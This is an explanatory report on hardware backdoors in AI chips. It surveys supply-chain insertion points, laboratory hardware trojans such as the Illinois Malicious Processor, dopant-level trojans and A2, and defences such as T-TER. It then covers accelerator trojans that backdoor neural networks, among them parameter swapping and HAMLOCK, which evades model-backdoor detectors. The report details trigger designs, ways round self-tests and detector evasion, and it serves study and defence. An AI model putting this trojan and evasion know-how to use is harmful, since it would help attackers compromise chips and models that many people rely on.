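# Hardware backdoors in AI chips: hidden circuits, hidden firmware, and the limits of detection

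## How AI chips are made and where a backdoor can be hidden

A hardware backdoor is a deliberate, undisclosed function in a chip, or in the code that runs inside it, that gives someone access to a machine or control over it. Some backdoors are hardware trojans, circuits made of a few extra or altered gates among billions. Others are firmware implants, code that sits in a device's own controllers below the operating system. Researchers have built both kinds in the laboratory. Governments and journalists have also accused manufacturers of shipping backdoors, as in the dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip.

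Hardware backdoors have become a more pressing concern as AI accelerators, chips specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, have spread. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators in use and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), although AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei have competing designs. Because so few designs are in use, one successfully inserted backdoor could reach a large part of the world's AI computing.

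Authors use "backdoor" and "trojan" differently. Some reserve "backdoor" for a secret function that the designer put in, and "trojan" for one that an outsider added later. *SENTAUR* (2024), a paper on assessing trojans with language models, leans toward this usage and attributes trojans to "unauthorized entities" in the supply chain. But Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues built a trojan and call it a backdoor in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026). This report uses "hardware backdoor" as the general term, regardless of who planted it, "hardware trojan" for a backdoor in the circuitry, and "firmware implant" for one in the code.

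### Transistors, cells and firmware

A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch. Nvidia says its Rubin GPU has 336 billion of them on two dies, which are separate pieces of silicon inside one package. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, which computes one simple function. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1.

Designers build a chip of 336 billion transistors from a library of standard cells, which are ready-made blocks of a few transistors that each perform one logic function. Software arranges millions of these cells in rows. Layers of metal wiring above the transistors connect the cells, and vertical connections called vias link one layer to the next. The pattern of vias is one of the main features an inspector with a microscope can use to tell one type of cell from another.

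A chip needs firmware to start up and manage itself. Firmware is software that a device stores in its own memory and runs on its own controllers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions one such controller in Nvidia GPUs, the "GPU System Processor". When the power comes on, the first instructions come from the boot ROM, a read-only memory. Unlike most other firmware, the code in the boot ROM can't be digitally edited. In a typical design, this code loads the next stage of firmware from rewritable flash memory and checks its signature before running it.

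To sign firmware, the maker reduces it to a short fingerprint and signs the fingerprint with a private key that only the maker holds. The device carries the matching public key. It recomputes the fingerprint of the code in flash and compares the result with the signed one, so changing a single byte makes the check fail. A valid signature proves only that the holder of the key approved the code, which may still be harmful.

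### Trigger and payload

A backdoor that was always active would soon attract attention, so most designs lie dormant until a condition called the trigger activates them. The payload is what the backdoor then does.

Suppose someone adds a small circuit to an accelerator that several customers share. The circuit compares the bits on 64 wires with one fixed number. When they match, it switches off the rule that stops one customer's program from reading another customer's memory. The number is the trigger, and switching off the rule is the payload. To activate the backdoor, an attacker who knows the number only has to include it in data that the chip will process.

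A tester who does not know the 64-bit value is very unlikely to find it by guessing. Sixty-four bits can form about 18 billion billion values, so at a billion random tries per second, finding the right one would take nearly 600 years on average. The comparison circuit would need fewer than a thousand transistors, which is less than one in 300 million of the transistors on a chip the size of Rubin.

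Triggers can also count events. A counter that activates the backdoor after a set number of multiplications, perhaps trillions, suits sabotage better than spying, because the attacker doesn't have to send the chip anything. The backdoor's payload might leak a key, corrupt results or shut the chip down.

### From design code to the data centre

Engineers design an accelerator by writing a specification and then describing the chip in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The code defines registers, which hold data, and the logic that acts on the data at each tick of the clock. Engineers buy some of this code from outside suppliers, who sell finished blocks for routine parts. To insert a backdoor at this stage, an attacker needs write access to the code, as an employee or as the supplier of a block, and a change that survives review and simulation. *SENTAUR*, which deals mainly with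 chips for embedded devices, describes design code as an easy place to insert a backdoor because it is still so flexible. The same paper attributes the habit of buying blocks and tools of uncertain reliability to deadlines and limited resources.

Software then turns the design code into a netlist, a list of standard cells and the wires between them. A large chip's netlist is far too long for an engineer to read, so a second program checks that it behaves the same way as the design code. Someone who compromised both programs, or a software library they both depend on, could add logic that appears in none of the files engineers review.

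In *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026) identify 717 possible attacks through design software and rate 60 of them as highly feasible. The 717 are combinations in a classification (how the attacker gets in, which stage the attack affects, what results), not incidents. The stronger evidence is that the team carried out three of the attacks on open-source tools such as Yosys, a program that produces netlists. Makers of leading AI chips rely on commercial tools, so the result applies to them only in part. Commercial tools can contain open-source code too, and Hashmat and colleagues point out that Cadence, a major vendor of commercial design software, acknowledges in its 2024 annual report that the open-source components in its products may introduce vulnerabilities.

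Before the design is complete, engineers add structures for testing and debugging that deliberately give deep access to the chip. Scan chains link the chip's registers so that a test machine can read their contents, and JTAG is a standard port for debugging a finished chip. A compromised tool could leave behind a hidden JTAG port. This backdoor would require little extra circuitry because the chip already contains most of what it needs.

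Placement and routing software then gives every cell a position and every wire a path. It produces the layout file, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, usually in the GDSII format. The design firm sends this file to the foundry, the factory that will make the chip, and from then on depends on other people to build what the file describes.

Dorschel and colleagues place their attacker at this hand-off. The attacker might intercept the file in transit, break into the portal through which the foundry receives it, or be a single foundry employee with access to the intermediate files. The researchers assume the attacker can only replace a standard cell with another from the same library, such as a gate with its logical inverse. This restriction makes the scenario more believable, because the swap requires no accomplices and no change to the manufacturing process. The attacker does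 need to understand the design. A layout describes geometry, so finding the one gate whose inversion would create a backdoor requires either a stolen netlist or a lot of work to reconstruct one.

The layout file is turned into masks, patterned plates that the foundry's machines use to print each layer onto a silicon wafer. A changed mask changes every chip printed from it. A foundry that was malicious as a whole could do much more, such as altering the doping, the trace impurities that determine how a transistor switches, without changing the layout. Dorschel and colleagues concede that no practical defence exists against an attacker with unlimited control over fabrication, so they study a weaker one.

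*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) applies a similar scenario to AI chips. An untrustworthy foundry or block supplier alters the circuit before fabrication, but the change must go undetected when the design firm tests the finished chips before selling them. The attacker speeds up the ageing of the multiply-accumulate unit, the circuit that does most of a neural network's arithmetic, so that the chip passes the test and makes errors later.

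In the next step, packaging, a plant cuts the wafer into dies and joins them with other components. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators combine two compute dies with eight stacks of HBM, a fast memory that sits beside the processor, the trade publication I-Connect007 reports. As of October 2025, all of TSMC's plants for this type of packaging were in Taiwan, so Nvidia's top chips still had to go there even when an American factory had made the silicon. A packaging plant in Arizona will probably open in 2027 or 2028. An attacker at this step would need a physical part that fits, such as a doctored memory stack or an additional die, which would be bigger and so harder to hide than a swapped gate. None of the three threat models above covers packaging, so they don't show how likely such an attack is.

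Server makers then mount the packages on boards with processors, network cards and power supplies. For its Vera Rubin generation, Nvidia counts more than a million rack components from 25 factory sites in Taiwan, and Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are among the partners that build the systems. Each server also contains controllers with their own firmware, such as the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administers the machine even when the main processor is off. A factory worker, or someone who intercepts the shipment, could try to rewrite the flash memory of one of these controllers. That requires physical access and a modified copy of the firmware, but no knowledge of how the accelerator works internally.

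The chip's circuitry is final by now, but its firmware can still change because makers issue updates after the sale. An outsider can insert code into an update only by stealing the signing key or finding a mistake in the signature check. The maker, or a government that can compel it, needs to do neither.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for AI laboratories that expect attacks by the most capable states. The draft would let only authorised, signed code run on the accelerators that handle the most sensitive models. It also calls for attestation, a signed report from the device stating which firmware it has loaded. Existing hardware falls short. On Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, code verification depends on a protected area of the server's main processor, whereas the draft calls for the accelerator to enforce it independently. Even a chip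 that met the whole standard would accept a malicious update signed with the real key.

A buyer therefore has to trust many firms at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data centre that rival states would both have to rely on, and names Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel among the companies that could have tampered with its chips. The paper finds it unclear what would give both sides enough confidence. It also says that most users need not worry about hardware backdoors, which seems right given what the attacks cost. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an adversary comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. An organisation like that could plausibly attempt any of the steps above, while a criminal group would probably be limited to attacking the firmware.

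### Hidden circuits and hidden code compared

| | Hidden circuit (hardware trojan) | Hidden code (firmware implant) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can insert it | Designers, suppliers of blocks or tools, people with access to layout files or masks, the foundry | The maker, a thief of the signing key, anyone who can write to a controller that does not check signatures |
| Can the owner remove it? | No, except by replacing the chip | Usually, by rewriting the flash memory with clean firmware |
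| Can the attacker change it later? | No | Yes, with another update |
| What trace it leaves | Extra or altered cells; sometimes a slight difference in power draw or timing | Altered bytes in a memory chip |

Code in the boot ROM belongs partly in each column. It is built into the silicon, so the owner cannot change it, as with the chip's logic gates.

The two kinds also differ in how precisely an attacker can aim them. An altered mask puts the same trojan into every chip of a production run, including those that inspectors test, so the trojan has to stay inactive in all of them until it is triggered. An attacker can add an implant to a single server on its way to one customer, which leaves far fewer copies to find.

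An attacker may be able to combine a hardware backdoor with a firmware one. A very small trojan that only disabled the firmware signature check would let the attacker load any firmware afterwards and change it at will. The hardware change, which is the difficult and permanent part of the work, would then need only a few gates.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Backdoors are deliberate, but chips also have accidental weaknesses, and some of these give an attacker just as much access to a machine. Rowhammer, a way of flipping bits in memory, is a good example because it now works on GPUs.

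Ordinary computer memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the system has to refresh every row, at least once every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the rows on either side. A program that repeatedly opens the same row between two refreshes can drain enough charge from a neighbouring row to flip a bit there, in memory it has no permission to access.

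*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that repeatedly accessing rows of an Nvidia GPU's memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect researchers had known about in the memory of ordinary processors for about a decade. The attack flipped only a few bits, and error correction, which repairs any single wrong bit in a small block of data, was enough to stop it. Nvidia recommended switching error correction on.

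GPUThor, the latest form, became public in August 2026 and gets past that defence. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) counted 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards with error correction off. They could test with error correction on only on the A6000. There they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which crashed the card, and also took full control of the host computer from an unprivileged program. They found no flips on the cards they tested with HBM, the kind of memory in Nvidia's large data-centre accelerators.

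Nothing about this weakness suggests that someone planted it. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium that passed Nvidia's guidance on to its members, describes Rowhammer as a general class of attack on DRAM that is not specific to Nvidia. A designer who wanted a backdoor would also be unlikely to choose one this unreliable. The A5000 gave about five times as many bit flips per gigabyte as the A4000, and Lin and colleagues spent four days searching for usable bits on the A6000.

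In other cases, it is harder to tell whether a flaw is deliberate. A debugging port left enabled by accident looks the same as one left enabled on purpose, and a careful attacker would prefer a backdoor that could pass for a mistake. Examining the chip can show what a circuit does, but an investigator would need the designers' records or testimony to find out why it is there.

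## Laboratory demonstrations of dormant hidden circuits

Researchers plant laboratory backdoors themselves, so there is no doubt that these are deliberate. They want to find out how small a circuit can be and still be useful to an attacker. How reliable their results are depends on how they tested the circuit. Many trojans have only been simulated, while others have run on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire by loading a new configuration. *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2021) notes that very few teams have had a foundry make a trojan in silicon. Designing even a test trojan by hand takes a lot of work, so *CITADEL* (2026) uses language models to produce more of them.

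### A processor with a hidden mode

In 2008, the best example of a malicious circuit that King, Tucek and colleagues could find was a simulated 406-gate circuit from IBM that only leaked the keys of one kind of encryption. *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* describes their attempt at a more general circuit, which gives the attacker a foothold and leaves the details of the attack to software. They modified Leon3, an open-source processor design, and called the result the Illinois Malicious Processor. It ran a complete Linux system on an FPGA at 40 MHz.

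They built two versions. The first disables memory protection, which keeps ordinary programs out of the operating system's memory, when a particular sequence of bytes enters the processor. A program with no special rights could then find its own entry in the system's records and make itself root, the administrator account that can do anything. This version added 959 gates to a design of about 1.79 million (0.05%) and 68 lines to the 11,195 lines of design code.

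The second version added 1,341 gates (0.08%) and 117 lines of code. It gives the processor a "shadow mode" that runs a hidden program from a reserved part of the cache, the small fast memory inside the processor. The operating system can't see the program there, and almost none of its activity reaches the wires outside the chip. The attacker delivers the program in an unsolicited network packet. The target machine discards the packet, but has to read it first to check it, which lets the circuit recognise the contents and copy them. In the team's demonstration, the hidden program monitored logins and accepted the password "letmein" for any account, including root. It removed itself after a successful login.

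Unlike with most hidden circuits, the attacker can change what this one does after manufacture by sending a different program through the same 1,341 gates. King and colleagues also wrote a program that collects users' passwords and sends them over the network, but they tested that one only in a simulator.

The hidden program takes cache away from other programs, which slows the machine down. When an attacker logged in with a root password they already knew and stole the password file, a set of benchmark programs slowed by 1.32%. Stealing the file through the backdoor slowed them by 1.34%, so the backdoor itself added almost no slowdown. Leaving it on all the time caused a 13% slowdown, which an attentive administrator might well notice.

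All of this assumes an attacker who can edit the design code. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) doubted that a foundry could do the same, because it receives only the finished layout. The foundry would have to fit new gates and wires into that layout, and these are the easiest thing to spot under a microscope. The researchers' own trojan, first presented in 2013, adds no gates or wires.

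### Changing the doping and leaving the wires alone

Doping means adding trace impurities to silicon. N-type doping supplies extra electrons, while P-type doping leaves a shortage of electrons, which behaves like mobile positive charge.

An inverter is a gate that outputs the opposite of its input. It has two transistors. One connects the output to the supply voltage, which stands for 1, when the input is 0. The other connects the output to ground, which stands for 0, when the input is 1. Becker and colleagues reversed the doping in parts of both transistors, which turned the first into a permanent connection to the supply and disconnected the second from ground. The modified gate outputs 1 whatever its input, but its wires and outlines are unchanged.

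Gates stuck at 1 resemble manufacturing defects, and the team cleverly found a circuit where an attacker could use them, a random number generator modelled on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. They worked on their own version of the design, not Intel's chips. Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

The generator fills two 128-bit registers with unpredictable physical noise, then encrypts the contents of one using the other as the key to produce a 128-bit random number. An outsider has one chance in 2^128 of guessing it. The trojan freezes all 128 bits of the key register and 96 bits of the other at values the attacker has chosen. Only 32 bits still vary, which leaves about 4.3 billion possible outputs. An attacker who knows the frozen values could try them all in less than five seconds at a billion per second.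 To everyone else the numbers still look random, because good encryption scrambles its input thoroughly even when most of it never changes, and they passed the standard statistical tests of the US standards institute, NIST. The team altered four of the 32 transistors in each frozen storage cell, or roughly 900 in total.

The generator also tests itself every time the chip powers up. It disconnects the noise source, feeds in a fixed sequence, and condenses the outputs into a 32-bit checksum that it compares with a stored value. Frozen registers produce the wrong outputs, but these can still give the right checksum, because a 32-bit checksum has only 4.3 billion possible values and a huge number of different outputs share each one. The test sequence never changes, so the attacker can simulate different sets of frozen values until one gives the right checksum. Becker and colleagues estimate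 that this takes about two billion tries on average, which is feasible. The trojan then passes the test at every power-up, and because the test still catches ordinary defects, nobody has a reason to distrust it.

One of Intel's security precautions had made this easier. Intel built the generator without scan chains or debugging ports so that nobody could use them to spy on it, which left the self-test as the only check.

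*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) proposes keeping the test sequence unknown until the foundry has finished the chip. In one variant, the buyer or a trusted third party then programs a secret key into the chip, and the sequence depends on that key. In the other, a remote server supplies a new sequence for each test. Frozen values that the attacker picked in advance would then match the expected checksum only about once in 4.3 billion tests. The fix is cheap and convincing against this trick, but it doesn't protect circuits without such a self-test.

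Becker and colleagues made a second trojan the same way. They altered two gates in an encryption circuit designed to hide its power draw. The gates still compute the right answer, but they use extra power for certain data, and someone who knows which data can recover the key from power measurements. In simulation, the correct key stood out with a correlation above 0.99.

Both trojans existed only as altered layouts and simulations, and neither is strictly dormant, since both are always active. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) considers this the main weakness of the approach. Doping can only change existing circuits, so a sophisticated trigger is hard to build, and a payload that is always on gives testers more chances to find it. *A2* mentions a later variant that reacts to dips in the supply voltage, but the attacker needs access to the device's power supply. *CRESS* (2026), a scheme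 for scoring such attacks, rates the power-leaking trojan as highly complex and places the attack at the foundry, where the attacker would first have to work out from the layout which gates to alter. The trojans were also claimed to be invisible, but about a year later *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) reported that an electron microscope can show the doping.

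### A trigger made of leaking charge

Yang and colleagues wanted a trigger circuit small enough for a foundry to hide. Their trojan, A2, counts rare events with a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, and activates its payload after enough of them. A digital counter would be the obvious design, but the one they built for comparison took 91 cells.

The capacitor is attached to a wire that hardly ever switches between 0 and 1 in normal use. Each time the wire does switch, a second, much smaller capacitor passes a little charge to the main one. If *S* is the supply voltage, *V* the voltage already on the main capacitor, and *r* the small capacitor's share of the total capacitance, the voltage rises by

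*r* × (*S* − *V*)

so each event closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. Meanwhile charge leaks away all the time. When the voltage passes a threshold, the payload acts.

The events must come quickly because the capacitor leaks charge between them. In an illustrative example (the numbers are not the team's), each event closes a tenth of the gap between the capacitor's voltage and the supply voltage, and the trigger activates at half the supply voltage. Seven events in quick succession bring the capacitor to 52%, which activates the trigger. If the events come so slowly that a fifth of the charge leaks away between them, the voltage levels off at about 36%, and the trigger never activates, even after a million events. Rare events scattered over weeks of normal use therefore don't add up, as they would in an ordinary counter.

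The team added A2 to the OR1200, a simple open-source processor, and had the chip made in a 65-nanometre process. They chose division by zero as the rare event because normal programs seldom attempt it and an attacker's program can repeat it in a tight loop. The payload sets the privilege bit, which determines whether the processor treats the running program as an ordinary one or as the operating system. An attacker who can run even an ordinary program on the machine can therefore take it over without physical access. A second trojan on the same chip used two capacitors and needed alternating signed and unsigned divisions, which makes accidental activation even less likely.

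Both triggers worked on all ten chips the team tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. When the wire switched 120 million times a second, the simpler trigger needed 7.4 events on average. At about 11 million times a second, it needed 11.6 events, and on two of the ten chips it did not activate at all. Once the events stopped, the trigger reset itself within about a microsecond. Heat speeds up the leakage, so a hotter chip needs more events. Yang and colleagues note that an attacker could tune the circuit to work only in the cold.

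The trigger measured 6.4 by 2 micrometres on a processor of 2.1 square millimetres, or about one part in 160,000 of the area. In the team's simulations, it drew at most half a microwatt, while the whole processor drew 16 to 24 milliwatts when running programs. None of the five ordinary benchmark programs set it off at any of the six temperatures. Five programs are a small sample, but even if a test did flip the privilege bit by accident, the tester would probably not notice, because most software runs the same with or without privileges.

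The experiment's weakness is that the team laid out the processor themselves and so knew what every wire did, whereas a foundry employee would not. Yang and colleagues did find the privilege bit in a netlist without meaningful names, but the processor was small and had a public specification.

Perez and Pagliarini studied an attacker employed at the foundry, who has only the finished layout but can recognise an encryption core in it by its regular structure. The attacker adds a circuit in the layout's gaps, using a standard function of commercial design software meant for late bug fixes. The circuit leaks the key two bits at a time by varying how much power it draws, and it runs only while the core is idle so that the core's own consumption doesn't obscure the signal. The team had a 65-nanometre chip manufactured with four encryption cores, each with its own trojan. The attack worked on every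 sample they tested, and they estimated that it takes a little over an hour to mount. However, the trojan activates after every encryption instead of staying dormant, and someone has to measure the chip's power draw to collect the key.

| Trojan | Added or altered | Trigger | Payload | How far tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues, memory access | 959 gates | A sequence of bytes | Memory protection off | FPGA |
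| King and colleagues, shadow mode | 1,341 gates | A network packet | Runs a hidden program | FPGA, partly simulator |
| Becker and colleagues, random numbers | About 900 re-doped transistors | None | Predictable keys | Simulation |
| Yang and colleagues, A2 | As little as one gate | Rare events in quick succession | Full privileges | Silicon, ten chips |
| Perez and Pagliarini, power leak | Sized to suit the target | End of each encryption | Leaks the key | Silicon, four cores |

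Later designs also use charge-based triggers. *TrappeD* (2020) puts one in a memory chip, where repeated access to a chosen address charges the capacitor, similar to the repeated access in a Rowhammer attack. The payload leaks data or makes memory cells lose their contents. *SenTrojan* (2026) moves the trigger outside the computer. One of its circuits sits on the board beside a light sensor and activates after about 2.5 seconds of light in the right range. Researchers have also continued to look for ways to hide triggers from design tools. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) hides the trigger logic inside the standard cells, where the netlist does not show it.

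### Filling the gaps and guarding the wires

A trojan like A2 needs empty space in the layout for its components and a route from there to a wire that matters for security. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) describes these requirements as the hardest part of the foundry attacker's job. Designers can try to eliminate either the space or the route.

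Chips have plenty of empty space because the software that places the cells has to leave room for wiring. Cells typically take up 60% to 80% of the area, and the software fills the gaps with filler cells that have no logical function, so an attacker can delete them without consequences. Designers can defend against this by filling the gaps with working circuits that they can test afterwards. If the foundry removes some of these circuits to make room for its own, the test fails.

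Filling the empty space in a layout works well against large trojans but poorly against small ones. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) calculated in *T-TER* that the digital version of A2 would need 1,444 placement sites, the small slots into which cells fit, in a 45-nanometre layout. The version with the capacitor needs only 20. Filling every site would leave too little room for the wires, so the practical maximum is about 95%. Trippel and colleagues filled a layout to that level, starting with the gaps nearest the critical wires, and the remaining space still had room for A2. Yang and colleagues had also objected that the filling must be free of redundancy and the test must cover all of it, or an attacker could replace a part that nobody checks.

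T-TER therefore protects the wires rather than the gaps. The designer marks the signals to protect, such as the privilege bit or the bits of an encryption key, and software traces which other wires feed into them. It then surrounds all these wires with guard wires on every open side, including above and below, so that a trojan has nowhere to attach. In a layout containing the same OR1200 processor that A2 had attacked, the guard wires covered 100% of the exposed surface of the chosen wires. They increased power use and reduced speed by less than 1%. Both effects were also small in the encryption core, which had more than a thousand signals to guard, although its wiring became noticeably denser.

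A foundry can also tamper with the guard wires, so the protection depends on inspecting them afterwards. If the foundry deletes a guard wire, a continuity test shows the break. If it moves a whole set of guard wires, the electrical interference between them and the critical wires changes. The hardest change to detect is a small detour in one guard wire, just wide enough to let a trojan's connection through, which may lengthen the wire by as little as 0.28 micrometres. Trippel and colleagues propose detecting such detours by sending a very fast electrical pulse down the wire and timing the reflection. In their simulation, existing laboratory equipment could detect the smallest detour with 99% confidence in at most 24 measurements.

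The team did not have a protected chip made, so all of these figures come from layouts and simulation. Someone also has to take the measurements on finished chips, through pins or sensors that the designer has provided. Trippel and colleagues dismiss a rival defence, an on-chip monitor that raises an alarm when certain wires switch too often, because a foundry could disable it. The same objection seems to apply to their own scheme if the sensors that check the guard wires are on the chip.

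T-TER excludes some attacks by design. It assumes that every step except fabrication is honest, so it would protect the wires of a design that already contained a backdoor, such as the Illinois Malicious Processor, just as it would those of a clean design. It targets added circuits, not changes to existing ones, such as re-doped transistors. In 2019 Trippel and colleagues could reasonably say that they knew of no trojan made by changing existing circuits that was both stealthy and controllable, but the cell swap that Dorschel and colleagues built in 2026 makes the omission harder to justify. T-TER also doesn't protect wires that the designer forgot to mark.

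### From small processors to AI chips

The OR1200 has about 100,000 gates, and the modified Leon3 had 1.8 million. Nvidia's Rubin has 336 billion transistors, and none of these teams attacked a chip with anywhere near that many.

A larger chip helps the attacker in one respect, because the trigger doesn't have to grow with the chip. Yang and colleagues expected A2 to be easier to build and harder to find in a large Intel or AMD processor, mainly because such a processor has far more wires that rarely switch and that a program can control.

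They foresaw that the attack would be harder on large processors, which contain several copies of the same unit, because the attacker can't be sure which copy will execute the trigger program. The trojan has to watch all of them or rely on luck. The problem is worse in an AI accelerator, which repeats its arithmetic units many times over, but accelerators are also built to run the same program on a great many units at once, so the attacker could probably reach the right one by using them all.

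The payload may be the bigger problem for an attacker. On the OR1200 processor, flipping one bit gives an ordinary program full control, but an accelerator shared by several customers may rely on many circuits to keep them apart, so flipping a single bit might do nothing or crash the chip. Perez and Pagliarini's attacker needed only to recognise one familiar block, which suggests encryption or signature-checking circuits would be easier targets than those that do the neural-network arithmetic.

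It is also unclear how A2's capacitor would behave in a modern manufacturing process. Yang and colleagues used a 65-nanometre process because it was cheap, but they considered it a bad choice for the attack, since charge leaks through the transistors' thin insulating layers. Newer processes insulate better, which should help the attack. But leading-edge transistors have a different shape, and the layout rules are much stricter. Trippel and colleagues argue that those rules slow down rearranging a layout, and a foundry has only about three months before the customer expects its chips.

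The evidence for A2's stealth also comes from those five benchmark programs. A large AI company runs its own code on many thousands of accelerators around the clock, and a wire that rarely switches in a benchmark could switch often in a training run. An attacker who has never seen that code would have to guess which wires stay quiet, or use a stricter trigger that takes up more space.

Most of these obstacles apply to an outsider who starts from the layout. An engineer at the design firm, or at a company that supplies it with finished blocks, already knows which wires matter and does not have to fit the hidden circuit into a gap in the layout. King and colleagues added theirs to a processor's design with 117 lines of code.

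## Experiments with hidden circuits in AI accelerators

A trojan in an ordinary processor has to target something valuable, such as the privilege bit that A2 flipped. In an AI accelerator, a trojan can do harm just by corrupting a few of the numbers that pass through the chip, because the answers computed from them are valuable targets too. Most of those numbers are parameters, also called weights, which are set during training. The accelerator multiplies the weights by the input, adds up the products and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. In a network that classifies images, the last layer produces a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

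Neural networks also tolerate small errors. This lets engineers save memory and time by rounding the parameters to 8-bit whole numbers, which is called quantisation. The owner therefore expects the chip's answers to differ slightly from the original model's. Even a good model makes mistakes, so one misread traffic sign would suggest that the model needs more training, and hardly anyone would suspect the chip.

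The attacker's main difficulty is that the chip is usually made before the model. An accelerator receives parameters in blocks, with no indication of which network they belong to or what they do. A trojan meant to cause one particular mistake therefore has to get this information another way.

### Swapping parameters as they load

Researchers first proposed hardware trojans against neural networks in 2018. In *Evil from Within*, presented in 2024, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues built a working trojan into the Xilinx Vitis AI DPU, a commercial accelerator design that runs on an FPGA. They targeted a network that recognises traffic signs, of the kind a self-driving car might use.

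Warnecke and colleagues started from a known attack in which someone alters a network's parameters so that it gives a chosen wrong answer whenever a trigger pattern, such as a sticker, appears in the picture. The altered parameters normally sit in the model file, where a defender can look for them. The researchers moved them into the chip. Their attacker adds an empty, programmable trojan during design or manufacture. Once the device is in use, the attacker obtains the trained model, works out which parameters to change, and loads the new values into the trojan.

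The trojan has room for only a few values, so the team looked for the smallest set of changes that would work. They retrained only the last layer, using 30 photographs of stop signs from their own city. With a trigger covering 2.25% of the image, an earlier method had to change 1,092 parameters to succeed 90% of the time. A method that allowed large changes needed to alter only 13, but 8-bit quantisation raised that number to 43,739. Quantisation rounds each parameter to one of 256 values between the smallest and largest parameter, so one unusually large parameter stretches the range and shifts nearly all the others. Penalising large changes reduced the number of changed parameters to 80, and to seven when the trigger covered 6.25% of the image.

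The trojan is in the part of the accelerator that copies parameters from the device's memory into a buffer on the chip. It compares the memory address of each transfer with a stored list. When an address matches, the trojan writes its own values into the buffer instead of the real ones. The rest of the chip then performs its computations correctly using the substituted values.

On the FPGA, seven parameter changes were no longer enough. With 30, the network read a stop sign bearing the trigger as a right-of-way sign 78.15% of the time, and the success rate levelled off at 83% after about 40 changes. The paper gives 30 parameters as 0.069% of the total, but that percentage matches the roughly 44,000 parameters in the network's last layer and is far too high for the whole network. The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and didn't slow it down. Accuracy on ordinary signs was about 94%, the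 same as for the clean model on the same chip. Quantisation had already lowered accuracy by three percentage points, far more than the backdoor did.

Checking the model file can't reveal this attack, because the false parameters exist only inside the accelerator. The file's fingerprint and signature are correct, a scanner that searches it for a backdoor reads only clean parameters, and the model gives the right answers on a trusted computer even when the trigger is in the picture. A tester could compare many of the chip's answers with those of the same quantised model running in software, but might see few differences without knowing the trigger. Warnecke and colleagues add that a difference would not show what the trigger is. They suggest shuffling the order in which parameters reach the chip, which would stop the trojan from finding its targets but would not expose it.

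The attack requires access twice, first to the chip's design and later to the device, for example in a repair workshop or through a remote update. Anyone with access to the device could try to alter the model file directly, so the trojan is useful mainly where the owner checks that file. Warnecke and colleagues delivered the false parameters by reloading the FPGA's configuration, which is impossible on a chip with fixed circuitry. Such a chip would need a hidden channel to receive the values, which they did not build and which might be harder to conceal than the circuit that swaps them. They say that the attack "carries easily over" to fixed chips such as Google's TPU, but they tested it only on the FPGA.

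### Half the backdoor in the model

An attacker who has the model while building the chip doesn't need that channel. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer who hands a trained model to a supplier that builds a custom accelerator for it. The supplier can alter both the model and the chip, and divides the backdoor between them.

The attacker changes one to three of the model's neurons, the units that each produce one activation, so that a square of 3 by 3 pixels in a picture makes them produce unusually large activations. The model alone still classifies the picture correctly. A small circuit in the chip monitors the same neurons. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign and eight for its exponent, which gives its rough size, so the circuit can detect a large activation from these bits without arithmetic. It then adds a large amount to the score of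 the attacker's chosen class.

The team tested the attack on four standard image collections, from handwritten digits to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It succeeded on 100% of triggered images with one altered neuron, and on 93% to 100% with three neurons in randomly chosen layers. Without the circuit, the altered model put at most 0.6% of triggered images into the attacker's class. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 2.8 percentage points.

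The circuit is tiny because the model does the difficult work of recognising the trigger. Design software estimated its area at 71 to 100 square micrometres in a 45-nanometre process, at most 0.1% of the area of the smallest accelerator in the study. The circuit increased power use by up to 3.4% in that accelerator and by no more than 0.05% in the other two. It stays the same size however large the chip is.

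HAMLOCK evaded every defence the team tried. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, which look for signs that a model has a backdoor, never flagged it, but they also missed DFBA, an ordinary backdoor used for comparison. STRIP and BBCaL, which look for suspicious inputs using only the model's answers, did little better than guessing on both attacks. IBD-PSC and TED, which look for triggered inputs with full access to the model, provide stronger evidence because they caught most of the DFBA inputs but did no better than chance on HAMLOCK. Retraining the model didn't help, even when the defender had examples of triggered images, because the model already classifies them correctly and retraining has no error to correct.

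A file check can miss HAMLOCK, as it can the parameter-swapping trojan, even though HAMLOCK changes the model's parameters. A customer who trained the model could compare the supplier's copy with the original, but Amgain and colleagues consider it practically impossible to read the parameters back from the finished device. If the customer downloaded a model that someone had already altered, the fingerprint would match because it was made from the altered version.

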